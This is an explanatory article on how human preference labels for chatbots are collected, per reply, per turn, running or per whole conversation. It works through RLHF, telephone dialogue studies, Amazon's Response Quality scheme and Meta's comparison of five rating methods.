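# Rating single replies, turns or whole conversations: the unit of human preference annotation

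## The three units a rater can be asked to judge

Human preference annotation means asking people which outputs of an AI system they prefer, or how good they find a particular one. Chatbot developers use the answers, called labels, to compare systems and to train them to give replies that people like better. The people who supply the labels, called raters or annotators, may be crowdworkers, specialists or ordinary users.

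A conversation with a chatbot spans many messages, so whoever collects labels must decide how much of it each label covers. A rater can judge one reply in its context, every reply in turn, or the conversation as a whole. This choice affects the price of the labels, how much raters agree, which faults they notice, and which behaviors a system learns when developers train it on the labels.

A turn is one message by one speaker. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, call two consecutive turns by different speakers an exchange. A six-turn conversation therefore contains three exchanges and gives a rater three messages by the AI system to judge.

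### A vague request, handled two ways

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to plan the family's dinners for next week, with no further details. In one version of the conversation, the assistant answers at once with a tidy list of seven dinners, including a lasagne and a prawn curry. The user replies that one child has coeliac disease and cannot eat wheat, and that nobody likes seafood. The assistant's new list leaves out the lasagne and the prawns but includes a stir-fry with ordinary soy sauce, which contains wheat. The user points this out, and in the sixth turn the assistant apologises and changes the sauce.

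In the other version, the assistant first asks how many people are eating and whether they avoid any foods. The user mentions the child and the seafood. The assistant's second message is a menu that fits, the user asks for a shopping list, and the assistant provides it in the sixth turn.

Asking first is not always better. The question would have wasted a turn for a user who lives alone and eats everything, and *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of how language models seek clarification, penalises needless turns. In the dinner case the question was clearly worth the extra turn, but whether a label reflects that depends on the unit the rater judges.

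### What the rater sees under each unit

In a reply-in-context judgment, the rater reads a fixed conversation history and judges a possible next message. Here the history is the user's opening request. The rater sees two candidates, the finished menu and the question about diets, and picks the better reply. (The screen may instead show a single candidate and ask for a score.) The user hasn't responded to either candidate yet, and nothing on the screen mentions a child with coeliac disease. A sensible rater may well pick the menu, because it appears to meet the request, while the question hasn't yet produced anything useful.

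Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that labels of this kind are one reason chatbots so often guess at a user's meaning. They suggest that raters tend to prefer complete but presumptuous answers because the value of a clarifying question is hard to assess from the conversation history alone. Shani and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*.

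A turn-level rating requires a conversation that has already taken place. The rater labels each of the assistant's three messages, typically on a short scale. Raters for *What is wrong with you?* (2022), a paper on automatic dialogue evaluation, gave every chatbot reply a 0 (dislike), 1 (somewhat like) or 2 (like). A running rating can look much the same on the screen, but at each of the same three points the rater scores the whole conversation so far. Suppose someone reads both dinner transcripts and scores each reply from 1 to 5 before uncovering the next message. The (invented) scores might be as follows.

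| Conversation and type of rating | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, turn-level | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Answers at once, running | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks first, turn-level | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks first, running | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The apology with the corrected sauce gets a 4 as a message because it fixes the problem. The running rating stays at 3 because the user has had to correct the assistant twice by then. Averaged over the conversation, the turn-level ratings are higher for asking first, by about 4.3 to 3.7. But the rating of the opening reply is still higher for the menu, which matters if a developer later trains on the labels one reply at a time.

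A dialogue-level judgment is one label for all six turns. The rater scores the conversation, or reads both conversations and chooses between them, and in this case would very probably prefer the assistant that asked. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used versions of the same question for single replies ("Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?") and whole dialogues ("Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"). Public chatbot arenas also collect votes on whole exchanges. A visitor chats with two anonymous models at once and, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), can continue until they prefer one.

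### Comparison or score, participant or reader, live or afterwards

Descriptions of annotation schemes often conflate the unit with other decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates some of these: how long a stretch the rater judges, how many items the rater judges together, and whether the rater watches or takes part. Each can vary while the others stay fixed.

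Raters can compare or score at any of the three levels. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the difference between comparing and scoring with a small model of a vote. A rater rejects two answers as both bad when neither meets the rater's mental threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. The "both bad" verdict therefore depends on the threshold. A plain choice between two answers should depend mostly on how they differ, which is the usual argument for pairwise comparison.

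Conversations are hard to compare reply by reply because they diverge after the first reply that differs. In the dinner example, the assistant's second message answers a complaint in one conversation and a list of facts in the other, so it makes little sense to ask which is the better reply. To compare replies after the first, the candidates need a shared history. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the customary way to get one: the rater chooses between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply. LMArena (2025), formerly Chatbot Arena, does something similar between votes, giving the winning reply to a new pair of models as context. The drawback is that the conversation never continues from the rejected reply, so a rater who picks the menu in the dinner example never sees how the conversation would have gone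 if the assistant had asked questions first.

The rater can be a participant, who held the conversation, or a reader, who has only the transcript. The parent who typed the dinner request knew about the coeliac child from the start and would have marked down the lasagne immediately, whereas a reader learns of the child in the third turn. Some schemes try to narrow this gap through instructions. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) had participants rate their own dialogues, then told outside readers to judge the same dialogues as if they were the users. However, such an instruction can't give readers facts that the user never typed.

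Reading is cheaper than conversing, as *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) points out, but a reader who gets an excerpt with one system response cannot see how the system recovers from a misunderstanding, as a reader with the full transcript can. There are also hybrids. In *ComperDial* (2024), a model produces a reply at every turn of a dialogue from the history up to that point, without a live partner, and readers then give the whole dialogue one score.

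The timing of a rating is a separate choice from its unit. A participant can rate each reply as it arrives or go back over the conversation at the end. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) used both methods, having people who talked with a small humanoid robot score every turn and then fill in questionnaires afterwards. A reader can do the equivalent of live rating by uncovering the transcript message by message, as in the table above. If that reader had seen both transcripts to the end before scoring, the first menu's score might have dropped from 5 to 3 and the clarifying question's might have risen to 5, but the unit would still have been the single turn.

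### How labels train a system

Most developers who train on human preferences use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model, altered to output one number instead of text. Finally, the model in training, called the policy, writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible replies for each conversation history.

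The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every item has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B, given the context *x*, depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

When the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so only the difference between the scores has meaning.

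To fit the reward model, developers use the formula and the model's current scores to compute the probability of each human choice. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen reply one point above the other, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen reply one point below. Reducing the loss moves the two scores towards agreement with the human choice. Developers can also use ratings, for instance by pairing a highly rated reply with a low-rated one to the same prompt.

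The policy then has to earn as much reward as possible without straying far from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *y* is a reply that the policy π writes in context *x*. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy tends to produce replies that score well with the reward model but that people don't like.

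The unit determines what *x* and *y* contain. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the completion has no influence on the next prompt. If raters preferred the menu to the question, the reward model will score such questions low and the policy will produce fewer of them. No user answers a question during this training, so it provides no evidence that the answer would have been useful. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction for evaluation between static tests, which fix the history in advance, and interactive tests, in which the model's reply changes what the user says next.

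With dialogue-level labels, A and B are whole conversations, including the user's messages, which the policy does not control. A person or simulated user has to hold those conversations before a rater can score them. The reward also arrives only at the end, so the training method has to work out which of the three replies earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it also arises outside chatbots. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner can mark single actions, praise the way it folded one item, or say that today's folding was better than last week's. The overall remark covers all of the folding but is less useful to the robot.

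### Agreement, sensitivity and the four questions

Two measures recur in studies of annotation. One is inter-rater agreement, which is how consistently different raters give the same item the same label. Researchers often report it as Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Raters can also agree on a wrong label. If ten raters see only the opening request, they may all choose the menu and miss the child.

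Sensitivity is how readily a method detects a real difference between two systems for a given amount of labelling. Suppose raters favour the better system in 70% of comparisons under one method and in 60% under another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the first method needs about 47 independent comparisons and the second needs about 194. A method can therefore cost less overall even if each label is more expensive.

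The choice of unit affects the cost of labelling, which is mostly the time raters spend reading or chatting. A rater who has gone through six turns can give three turn-level ratings with little more effort than one overall score. Comparing two conversations roughly doubles the reading. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for longer conversations, calls the human labelling they need "prohibitively expensive" and generates training pairs automatically instead.

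The units can also be compared on noise, meaning how much a label would change with a different rater, or with the same rater a week later. When rating a whole conversation, each rater must decide how heavily to weigh a bad start against a good finish. Smith and colleagues point to psychological work predicting that first and last impressions will count for more than the middle.

The third question is which faults a label can capture and whether a developer can locate them afterwards. A rater cannot see a contradiction between the second and sixth turns by reading either one alone, so *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) has raters judge consistency over the entire conversation. But a developer cannot tell from a score of 3 for the whole dinner conversation that the problem was the soy sauce.

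Finally, the unit of judgment affects which behaviours training on the labels can reward. A clarifying question takes up a turn, and its benefit comes later, so a rater who sees only the question can count the delay but has to imagine the benefit. Raters can judge more than one reply without judging the full conversation. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters answer each candidate's clarifying question, read what the model does with the answer, and only then choose.

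## Telephone systems and voice assistants: ratings after the call, during it and reply by reply

The choice of which unit to rate predates language models. It arose in the 1990s with automated telephone services, because a caller might need to answer one question or nine to get a train time. The people running these services wanted to know how satisfied callers were and which part of the system to fix.

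### One score after the call

In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two train timetable systems. One checked what it had heard with explicit yes-or-no questions. The other included the check in its next question, by naming the departure city when it asked when the caller wanted to leave. The system with explicit checks completed more tasks, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the comparison could not show whether task completion or dialogue length mattered more.

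Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to settle such trade-offs with callers' own ratings. Callers carry out set tasks and fill in a satisfaction survey afterwards. Researchers compare the details that the system and caller settled on (cities, times) with the correct ones. They express the match as kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everything matches. They also count costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs, meaning utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the survey score:

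$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, z(\kappa) - \left[\, w_1 z(c_1) + w_2 z(c_2) + \dots + w_n z(c_n) \,\right]$$

Here α is the weight on task success, each *c* is a cost and each *w* is its weight. The function *z* converts a measure to its distance from the average in standard deviations, so the weights are comparable even when one measure is a count and another is in seconds.

In the paper's worked example, which uses invented data for sixteen callers, task success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get 0.78. The total number of utterances is left out because long calls nearly always have many repairs. The quicker system scores higher overall despite completing fewer tasks, though the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

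The formula fits real calls less closely. For TOOT, a telephone system for train schedules, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* found that speech recognition, task success and elapsed time together explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction. The formula also generalizes poorly. Deriu and colleagues note that it could not distinguish between groups of users, and *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems* (Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, 2009) said there was still no common model for different systems and users.

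Even a perfect fit would not show where a call went wrong. The formula adds up repairs over the whole call, so ten repairs in a row at the start lower the score as much as ten scattered ones. Walker and colleagues suggested a way to score part of a call, such as the stretch where the system corrects the departure city. They count successes, repairs and the formula's other inputs within that stretch and apply the weights fitted to whole calls. This assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with the call also predicts satisfaction with its parts, an assumption they said still needed testing.

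Later attempts to work backwards from an overall score are not encouraging. In 2010 Sunao Hara and colleagues tried to infer satisfaction at each point of a conversation from users' final ratings of a music retrieval system, but their results were close to chance.

### A running rating by experts

Partly because of that failure, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) collected labels for each exchange in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*. Their measure, Interaction Quality, is a running rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) that experts give while listening to a recorded call. A system that could predict this rating during a call could change its strategy or pass a struggling caller to a human operator, whereas a survey comes too late for that.

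The recordings came from Let's Go, a bus information line in Pittsburgh. In one of the worse calls, someone asks for the 28X bus and the system recognizes this as 56C. Many exchanges later, it has recorded the airport as both the start and the end of the journey, and it asks for a different stop. A running rating can register this kind of trouble, where the call as a whole is worse than any single prompt in it.

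Three advanced students of computer science and engineering rated 200 calls, or 4,885 exchanges, under fairly strict rules. Every call starts with a score of 5. The score normally changes by no more than one point per exchange, though sudden frustration can lower it by two, and a rater can go straight to 1 if the dialogue collapses. After a long bad stretch, the score should recover slowly. When a caller starts an unrelated query, the rater judges it independently but starts from the last score.

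The raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means two raters put the items in the same order and 0 means their orderings are unrelated. They agreed much less on the exact score (kappa 0.31), and on 21% of exchanges all three gave different scores. This ruled out a majority vote, so Schmitt and colleagues used the median of the three scores as the label. Individual raters matched the median 70% of the time and the rounded mean 61% of the time, which Schmitt and colleagues took as evidence that the median is the more objective label. The median matches more often partly because it is always one of the three scores, while the rounded mean may not be.

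The shared rating rules probably also account for part of the 0.72 correlation, though that doesn't make the ratings wrong. If every call starts at 5 and moves in small steps, two raters who merely notice that a call is getting worse will produce similar sequences.

Experts' ratings may also differ from the callers' own. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) compared the two in a laboratory study with 38 users, 128 calls and 2,897 exchanges. The experts' running ratings correlated at 0.66 with those the users gave during their own calls. Ultes and colleagues concluded that expert ratings are usually good enough, given that real callers would otherwise have to press a button or speak a score after every exchange. That would lengthen the call and might put them off calling again.

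### Amazon's comparison of running and turn-level ratings

A bus information line handles one kind of request, but a user of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, may ask for music, cancel an appointment and check the weather within a minute. It isn't obvious what the quality "so far" means across all three. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, therefore designed a turn-level rating called Response Quality.

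Its scale rates how well each reply serves the user's goal. A reply gets 1 if the system fails to understand the goal, 2 if it understands the goal but does nothing to satisfy it, and 3, 4 or 5 if it satisfies the goal partly, mostly or completely. Raters hear the full conversation but no longer have to keep track of its quality before the reply they are rating. They also consider what the user does next, and it counts against the reply if the user rephrases the request or sounds annoyed.

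To test the scheme against running ratings, the Amazon team gave eight users 30 goals to pursue with Alexa. The users rated each response by itself for 15 goals and rated the interaction so far at every turn for the other 15. Annotators then rated the same turns, using Response Quality for the first set and the Interaction Quality scheme for the second.

| | Response Quality | Running rating |
|---|---|---|
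| Goals | 15 | 15 |
| Turns annotated | 950 | 700 |
| Annotators | 3 | 3 others |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with users' ratings | 0.76 | 0.36 |

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a fuller account of the same study, gives the running-rating figures as 0.20 and 0.32. These differ from those above, but Response Quality comes out well ahead with either set.

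The cause of the margin is less clear. The 950 turns came from eight people pursuing 15 goals, so they amount to far fewer than 950 independent observations. With only three annotators per scheme, one careless or idiosyncratic person could also move the figures. The turns differed between schemes as well, because each scheme had its own goals. The running set was smaller because the researchers dropped turns on which users were unsure of their own running rating. Removing these hardest cases should, if anything, have helped the running ratings. The users' uncertainty also suggests that they found the task difficult themselves.

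The 0.76 correlation compares annotators' ratings of single responses with users' ratings of single responses, while the 0.36 compares annotators' running ratings with users' running ratings. Neither figure measures how well a scheme predicts users' satisfaction with the whole conversation, so a developer could not use them to choose the scheme that predicts it better.

I think the task boundaries are the most likely cause of the low agreement. The annotators giving running ratings had to mark where one task ended and an unrelated one began, and their agreement on this was barely above chance (kappa 0.16). Two annotators who restart their ratings at different points can disagree for many turns afterwards, even if they would judge every single reply alike. On the bus line, where most calls had one purpose, the correlation between raters was 0.72. The Amazon result is therefore good evidence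 against running ratings for sessions that switch between tasks, but it doesn't show that running ratings are unreliable in general.

Besides dropping the running tally, Response Quality supplied a scale tied to goals and let annotators use the next user message. Either of these changes could have raised agreement even if the tally had stayed. Expertise also played a part. When three novices used the scheme on 400 turns, their correlation was 0.75, lower than 0.94 but still high.

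### Adding turn ratings up to a conversation

Even when turn-level ratings are consistent, their average can't always replace an overall rating. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user asks for a cab to work, and the assistant asks for a time (rated 5) and then for confirmation of a $50 ride (5). The user says no and asks to cancel, but the assistant confirms the booking and charges the card (1). The turn ratings average 3.7, while the overall rating is 1.

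The 2020 model tries to learn how much each turn should count. A neural network reads the whole dialogue and predicts a Response Quality rating for every turn. It then combines these predictions using learned weights, a technique known as attention, and uses the result along with its general representation of the dialogue to predict the user's overall rating. Training uses both kinds of label at once, through the loss

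$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{2\sigma_t^2} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_d}{2\sigma_d^2} + \log \sigma_t + \log \sigma_d$$

where the first two terms contain the mean squared errors on turn ratings and dialogue ratings. The model learns the two noise parameters σ from the data. A larger σ makes the corresponding errors count for less, and the logarithms stop the model from ignoring both tasks by making both parameters huge.

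Bodigutla and colleagues had 20,167 turns from 3,129 dialogues, and held back a tenth for testing and another tenth for validation. After training on the rest, the noise term σ² was 1.2 times as large for dialogue ratings as for turn ratings, which they read as higher variance in the dialogue ratings. This is weak evidence about the unit, because experts rated the turns and users rated the dialogues, so the ratio doesn't separate the effect of the unit from that of the kind of rater. The ratio also partly reflects how hard each rating is to predict from the available data, since for any fixed set of predictions the loss is lowest when each σ² equals the mean squared error for that rating.

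The model's predictions correlated at 0.70 with users' overall ratings. An earlier model that used a plain average of predicted turn ratings reached 0.63, and a network with similar inputs but no turn ratings reached 0.66. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the gain from weighting turns is uncertain. In one printed example with twelve turns, the unsatisfactory turns mostly get the higher weights, but the weights range only from 0.073 to 0.090, so the result is still close to a plain average.

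Averaging can also be too harsh. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues (2023), also at Amazon, give the example of a user who asks for the Giants score and hears about the New York football team. The user says they meant the San Francisco baseball team and gets the right information at once. The first reply failed, but Komma and colleagues consider the dialogue good because people misunderstand and correct each other all the time.

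Experts rated every turn of 3,569 dialogues and then each dialogue as a whole. An existing model estimated whether each turn was defective. Averaging those estimates identified only 54% of the dialogues that experts had rated 3 or lower. A new model trained on the experts' dialogue ratings identified 83%, with slightly more false alarms. The best rule for combining turn estimates, which also flagged a dialogue if its last turn looked bad, identified 73%.

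The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because it was compared with fixed formulas that had not been trained on these dialogues. The inputs were also automatic turn estimates, and averages of human turn ratings might have done better. Still, the new model got its information about turns from the same existing model, so it evidently learned something about combining them from the labels for whole dialogues. The experts' overall ratings correlated closely with goal completion (0.86), much as one would expect from PARADISE.

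### Readers' ratings and participants' ratings

The conversations discussed so far had goals, which gave an outside rater something to check. *What is wrong with you?* covers open-ended chat between Alexa users and a chatbot. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when they finished. Experienced annotators later marked each response in 687 of these conversations as appropriate or not, and scored each conversation as a whole from 1 to 5.

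The average of the annotators' turn labels correlated at 0.50 with their overall scores, but at only 0.16 with the users' scores. An automatic measure of the sentiment in users' words and voices correlated about as well with the annotators' overall scores (0.48) and much better with the users' scores (0.38). In a short early report, *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) had described the same pattern and also found that later turns mattered more to the overall score.

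The researchers offer several explanations. Annotators can reread a conversation, while someone speaking may have forgotten the beginning by the end. Annotators worked from transcripts, so they could miss the tone of voice. Ratings on a five-point scale are also noisy.

The 0.50 comes from annotators who judged the turns and the conversation in the same sitting, so a strict or lenient person could push both ratings in the same direction. The sentiment measure has a similar advantage with users, because it draws on the speech of the person who gave the rating. The study shows that good marks for individual replies are a poor guide to whether this kind of user enjoyed the chat. A direct comparison of the two groups' overall scores would be needed to tell how much of the gap comes from the unit and how much from asking somebody else.

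Outsiders did much better than this in the bus study (0.66). There, the calls had a clear purpose, and both groups gave the same kind of rating and started every call with a rating of 5.

Open-ended chat also seems to make turn ratings themselves less consistent, since it is easier to agree on whether an assistant cancelled an appointment than on whether a remark about films was interesting. For ConTurE, a set of 119 written chatbot conversations with 1,006 rated replies, three crowdworkers judged each reply and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.31. Alpha is a different statistic from the correlation of 0.94 for Response Quality, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that rating single turns will itself produce high agreement.

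ConTurE offers some support for using the user's next message to judge a reply, as Response Quality raters do. A model trained on spoken chats to predict the sentiment of the user's next utterance had a correlation of 0.34 with the crowdworkers' labels. A model trained on annotators' labels for spoken replies had almost no correlation with them, though it did better on new conversations of the kind it was trained on. However, the user's reaction needs interpretation, since sentiment software may count a plain "no" as negative even when it simply answers the chatbot's question.

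### What a running rating carries over

Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2016), in *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation*, showed that a running rating depends mostly on earlier exchanges. They predicted experts' Interaction Quality ratings from automatic measurements such as speech recognition errors. Predictions from the current exchange alone had a correlation of 0.46 with the experts' ratings, while predictions from totals and averages over the dialogue so far reached about 0.73. Adding the current exchange to all the measurements of earlier context made no significant difference.

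The schemes also differ in what raters take into account. Interaction Quality raters scored each exchange without considering what the user would say next. Response Quality raters scored only the system's reply, using both the earlier conversation and the user's next message to judge it. This method is useful for finding faulty replies, while a running rating is better for deciding during a call whether to bring in a human.

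A faulty reply shows up in running ratings as a drop, but the Interaction Quality rules can make that drop smaller. In the cab booking example, the first two exchanges would get 5. When the assistant ignores the cancellation and charges the card, the normal limit of one point per exchange gives 4, and sudden frustration would permit 3. A rater who thinks the dialogue has collapsed can give 1, which is the turn-level rating in any case.

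## Meta's comparison of five ways to rate chatbots

At Meta's research laboratory, Smith and colleagues tried five rating schemes on the same small family of chatbots, to find out which scheme needed the least labour to show that one chatbot was better than another. The chatbots held open-ended conversations with no set task. The experiments on telephone systems and voice assistants each covered one or two rating schemes.

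### Choosing between whole conversations

One of the five methods, Acute-Eval, came from the same laboratory. Researchers had mostly asked people either to choose between two single replies or to hold a conversation and score it at the end. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) objected to both in *ACUTE-EVAL*. Comparing single replies can't show that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. Scoring a whole conversation can, but some people score more generously than others, and the first chatbot a person talks to affects how they score the next.

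Acute-Eval shows a reader two finished conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person. The reader, who took part in neither conversation, picks the better chatbot. Holding the conversations first adds labour, but *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) points out that researchers can use each one in several comparisons.

They can also replace the human partner by having each chatbot talk to itself, which is called self-chat. In the 2019 tests, self-chats ranked most chatbots much as conversations with people did. The exception was a chatbot from Hugging Face, which came fourth of seven when it talked to people but degenerated quickly and came last when it talked to itself.

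Li and colleagues also tested 13 wordings of the question. About 20 people answered each one, comparing a human speaker with a weak, repetitive chatbot. When the question supposed that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, 87% named the same speaker as the more interesting. When it asked only who was more boring, 70% agreed. With so few answers and one hand-picked pair of conversations, that gap could be due to chance.

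### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

In the 2022 study, crowdworkers chatted in the role of a character described in two sentences. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" from the person and ended when each side had sent six messages. Raters judged preference, humanness and interestingness, using questions worded as in Acute-Eval or adapted for single replies, such as choosing the reply or speaker that "sounds more human".

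| Method | Rater | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
| Paired turns | Participant | Chooses between replies from two chatbots at every turn, and the chat continues from the chosen reply |
| Paired dialogues | Reader | Chooses between two finished conversations with people (Acute-Eval) |
| Paired self-chats | Reader | Chooses between two conversations that chatbots held with themselves |
| Turn ratings | Participant | Marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting |
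| Final scores | Participant | Scores the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end |

Comparing two chatbots on one question took an average of 5.73 hours of crowdworkers' time with paired turns and 6.03 with paired dialogues. Rating one chatbot on all three questions took 4.39 hours, which covers both turn ratings and final scores because the same participants gave them in the same chat. Comparing two chatbots on all three questions therefore takes about 8.8 hours with ratings and 17.2 with paired turns. Ratings of four chatbots also allow six comparisons without further work. However, scores shifted from day to day, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so the researchers had to collect ratings for all four chatbots at the same time. Anyone adding a fifth would probably have to rate the first four again.

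The chatbots belonged to Meta's BlenderBot family, which *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) introduced. The main one had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on conversations meant to teach personality, knowledge and empathy, and required every reply to be at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

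Each comparison changed one of these features. In the length pair, the other chatbot was the same model without the minimum reply length, and its replies averaged about 9.5 tokens instead of 21. In the size pair, the other chatbot had only 90 million parameters. In the fine-tuning pair, the other chatbot was the same size but had been trained only on Reddit discussions.

### A different winner for each pair

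The table shows how often the main chatbot won on preference. For the two rating methods, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of both chatbots at random and counted how often the main chatbot's were higher.

| Pair | Paired turns | Paired dialogues | Paired self-chats | Turn ratings | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Size | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
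| Fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

The Reddit-trained chatbot often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice this at once while chatting, but someone who only reads the conversation may miss it. The gap was even wider on humanness, at 93% for paired turns and 54% for paired dialogues. Participants' typed reasons fit the explanation, since those who chose the fine-tuned chatbot often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges".

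But taking part can't be the whole explanation, because the people who gave turn ratings also took part, and their ratings produced a win rate of only 64%. They saw one reply at a time, and a reply that ignores a question is presumably easier to notice next to one that answers it.

With the length pair, the paired methods made the difference in length easy to see, and a reader comparing two whole conversations saw it six times. Participants who saw the replies singly marked 71% of the shorter ones and 70% of the longer ones as engaging. The paired methods may have picked up a real difference that ratings missed, or they may have encouraged people to choose by length. On interestingness, the longer replies had an advantage even when participants saw them singly (44% to 35%), so at least part of the difference doesn't depend on seeing the replies side by side.

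People still tend to choose longer answers from current models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from a French chatbot arena. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after allowing for formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote it. Bold text was also associated with winning, but much less so in conversations of several turns. Longer answers may be more complete, so the preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. The preference is more worrying in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) describes the same tendency even when longer answers are no safer.

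The results comparing the larger and smaller chatbots are mostly inconclusive. Smith and colleagues propose that subtle differences show up better over a whole conversation, which would explain why final scores did best. But the average final scores on preference were 4.19 for the larger chatbot and 3.97 for the smaller one, and with about 68 scores for each, a gap of 0.22 could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for humanness, where the averages were 4.49 and 3.94 and the win rate was 66%. In the paired turns, people often mentioned hiking, the beach or dogs when explaining why they chose either chatbot, so when two chatbots are about equally good, people may choose the topic they like.

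The larger chatbot also may not be the better one. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the 2.7-billion-parameter model beat a 9.4-billion-parameter version in 56% of comparisons on engagingness. If the two chatbots in the size pair were about equally enjoyable, the 49% from paired turns would be accurate, not a sign that the method is insensitive.

The methods differ in who did the rating as well as in the unit rated. Participants rated paired turns, while readers rated paired dialogues, and no method had participants choose between two conversations they had just held. The gap between 93% and 70% therefore reflects both the effect of judging single turns and the effect of taking part. The conversations used for paired turns could also contain replies from both chatbots. If a participant chose the fine-tuned chatbot's reply, the Reddit-trained one had to continue from a reply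 it might never have written, so the method can hide problems that a chatbot's own earlier replies would have caused.

### How 82% of turns became 93% of conversations

The 93% also depends on how the researchers combined the turns. The fine-tuned chatbot won 80% of all choices on preference, and 82% when they left out the first reply, which is usually a greeting. It won 93% when they used winner-takes-all aggregation, which awards each conversation to the chatbot that won most of the five remaining turns.

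Smith and colleagues assumed that the main chatbot was the better one and chose these settings because they gave the clearest separation, so the 93% is a best case. The plain figure of 82% is fairer to compare with the 70% from paired dialogues, and it is still clearly higher.

Most of the rise from 82% to 93% is arithmetic. If a chatbot has an 82% chance of winning each turn, independently of the others, its chance of winning at least three turns out of five is

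$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.82^{k}\, 0.18^{5-k} \approx 0.96$$

By the same formula, winner-takes-all raises a 67% chance per turn to 80% but a 52% chance to only 54%, so it enlarges a clear lead much more than a narrow one.

Scoring each conversation by which chatbot won more turns also loses information, because a win by three turns to two counts as much as a win by five to nil. The percentages for the separate turns fit a total of 27 conversations. In that case, 93% is 25 of 27 conversations and 82% is 111 of 135 turns. If the turns are independent, the 93% is weaker evidence of a preference than the 82%, because it is about 4.4 standard errors from an even split and the 82% is about 7.5 (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation).

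To estimate how many hours each method needs to reach a statistically significant result, Smith and colleagues went back to counting single turns because winner-takes-all required more conversations. Winner-takes-all results also varied more. Across 45-minute blocks of work on the size pair, the standard deviation of the win rate was 24 percentage points with winner-takes-all and 8 without it.

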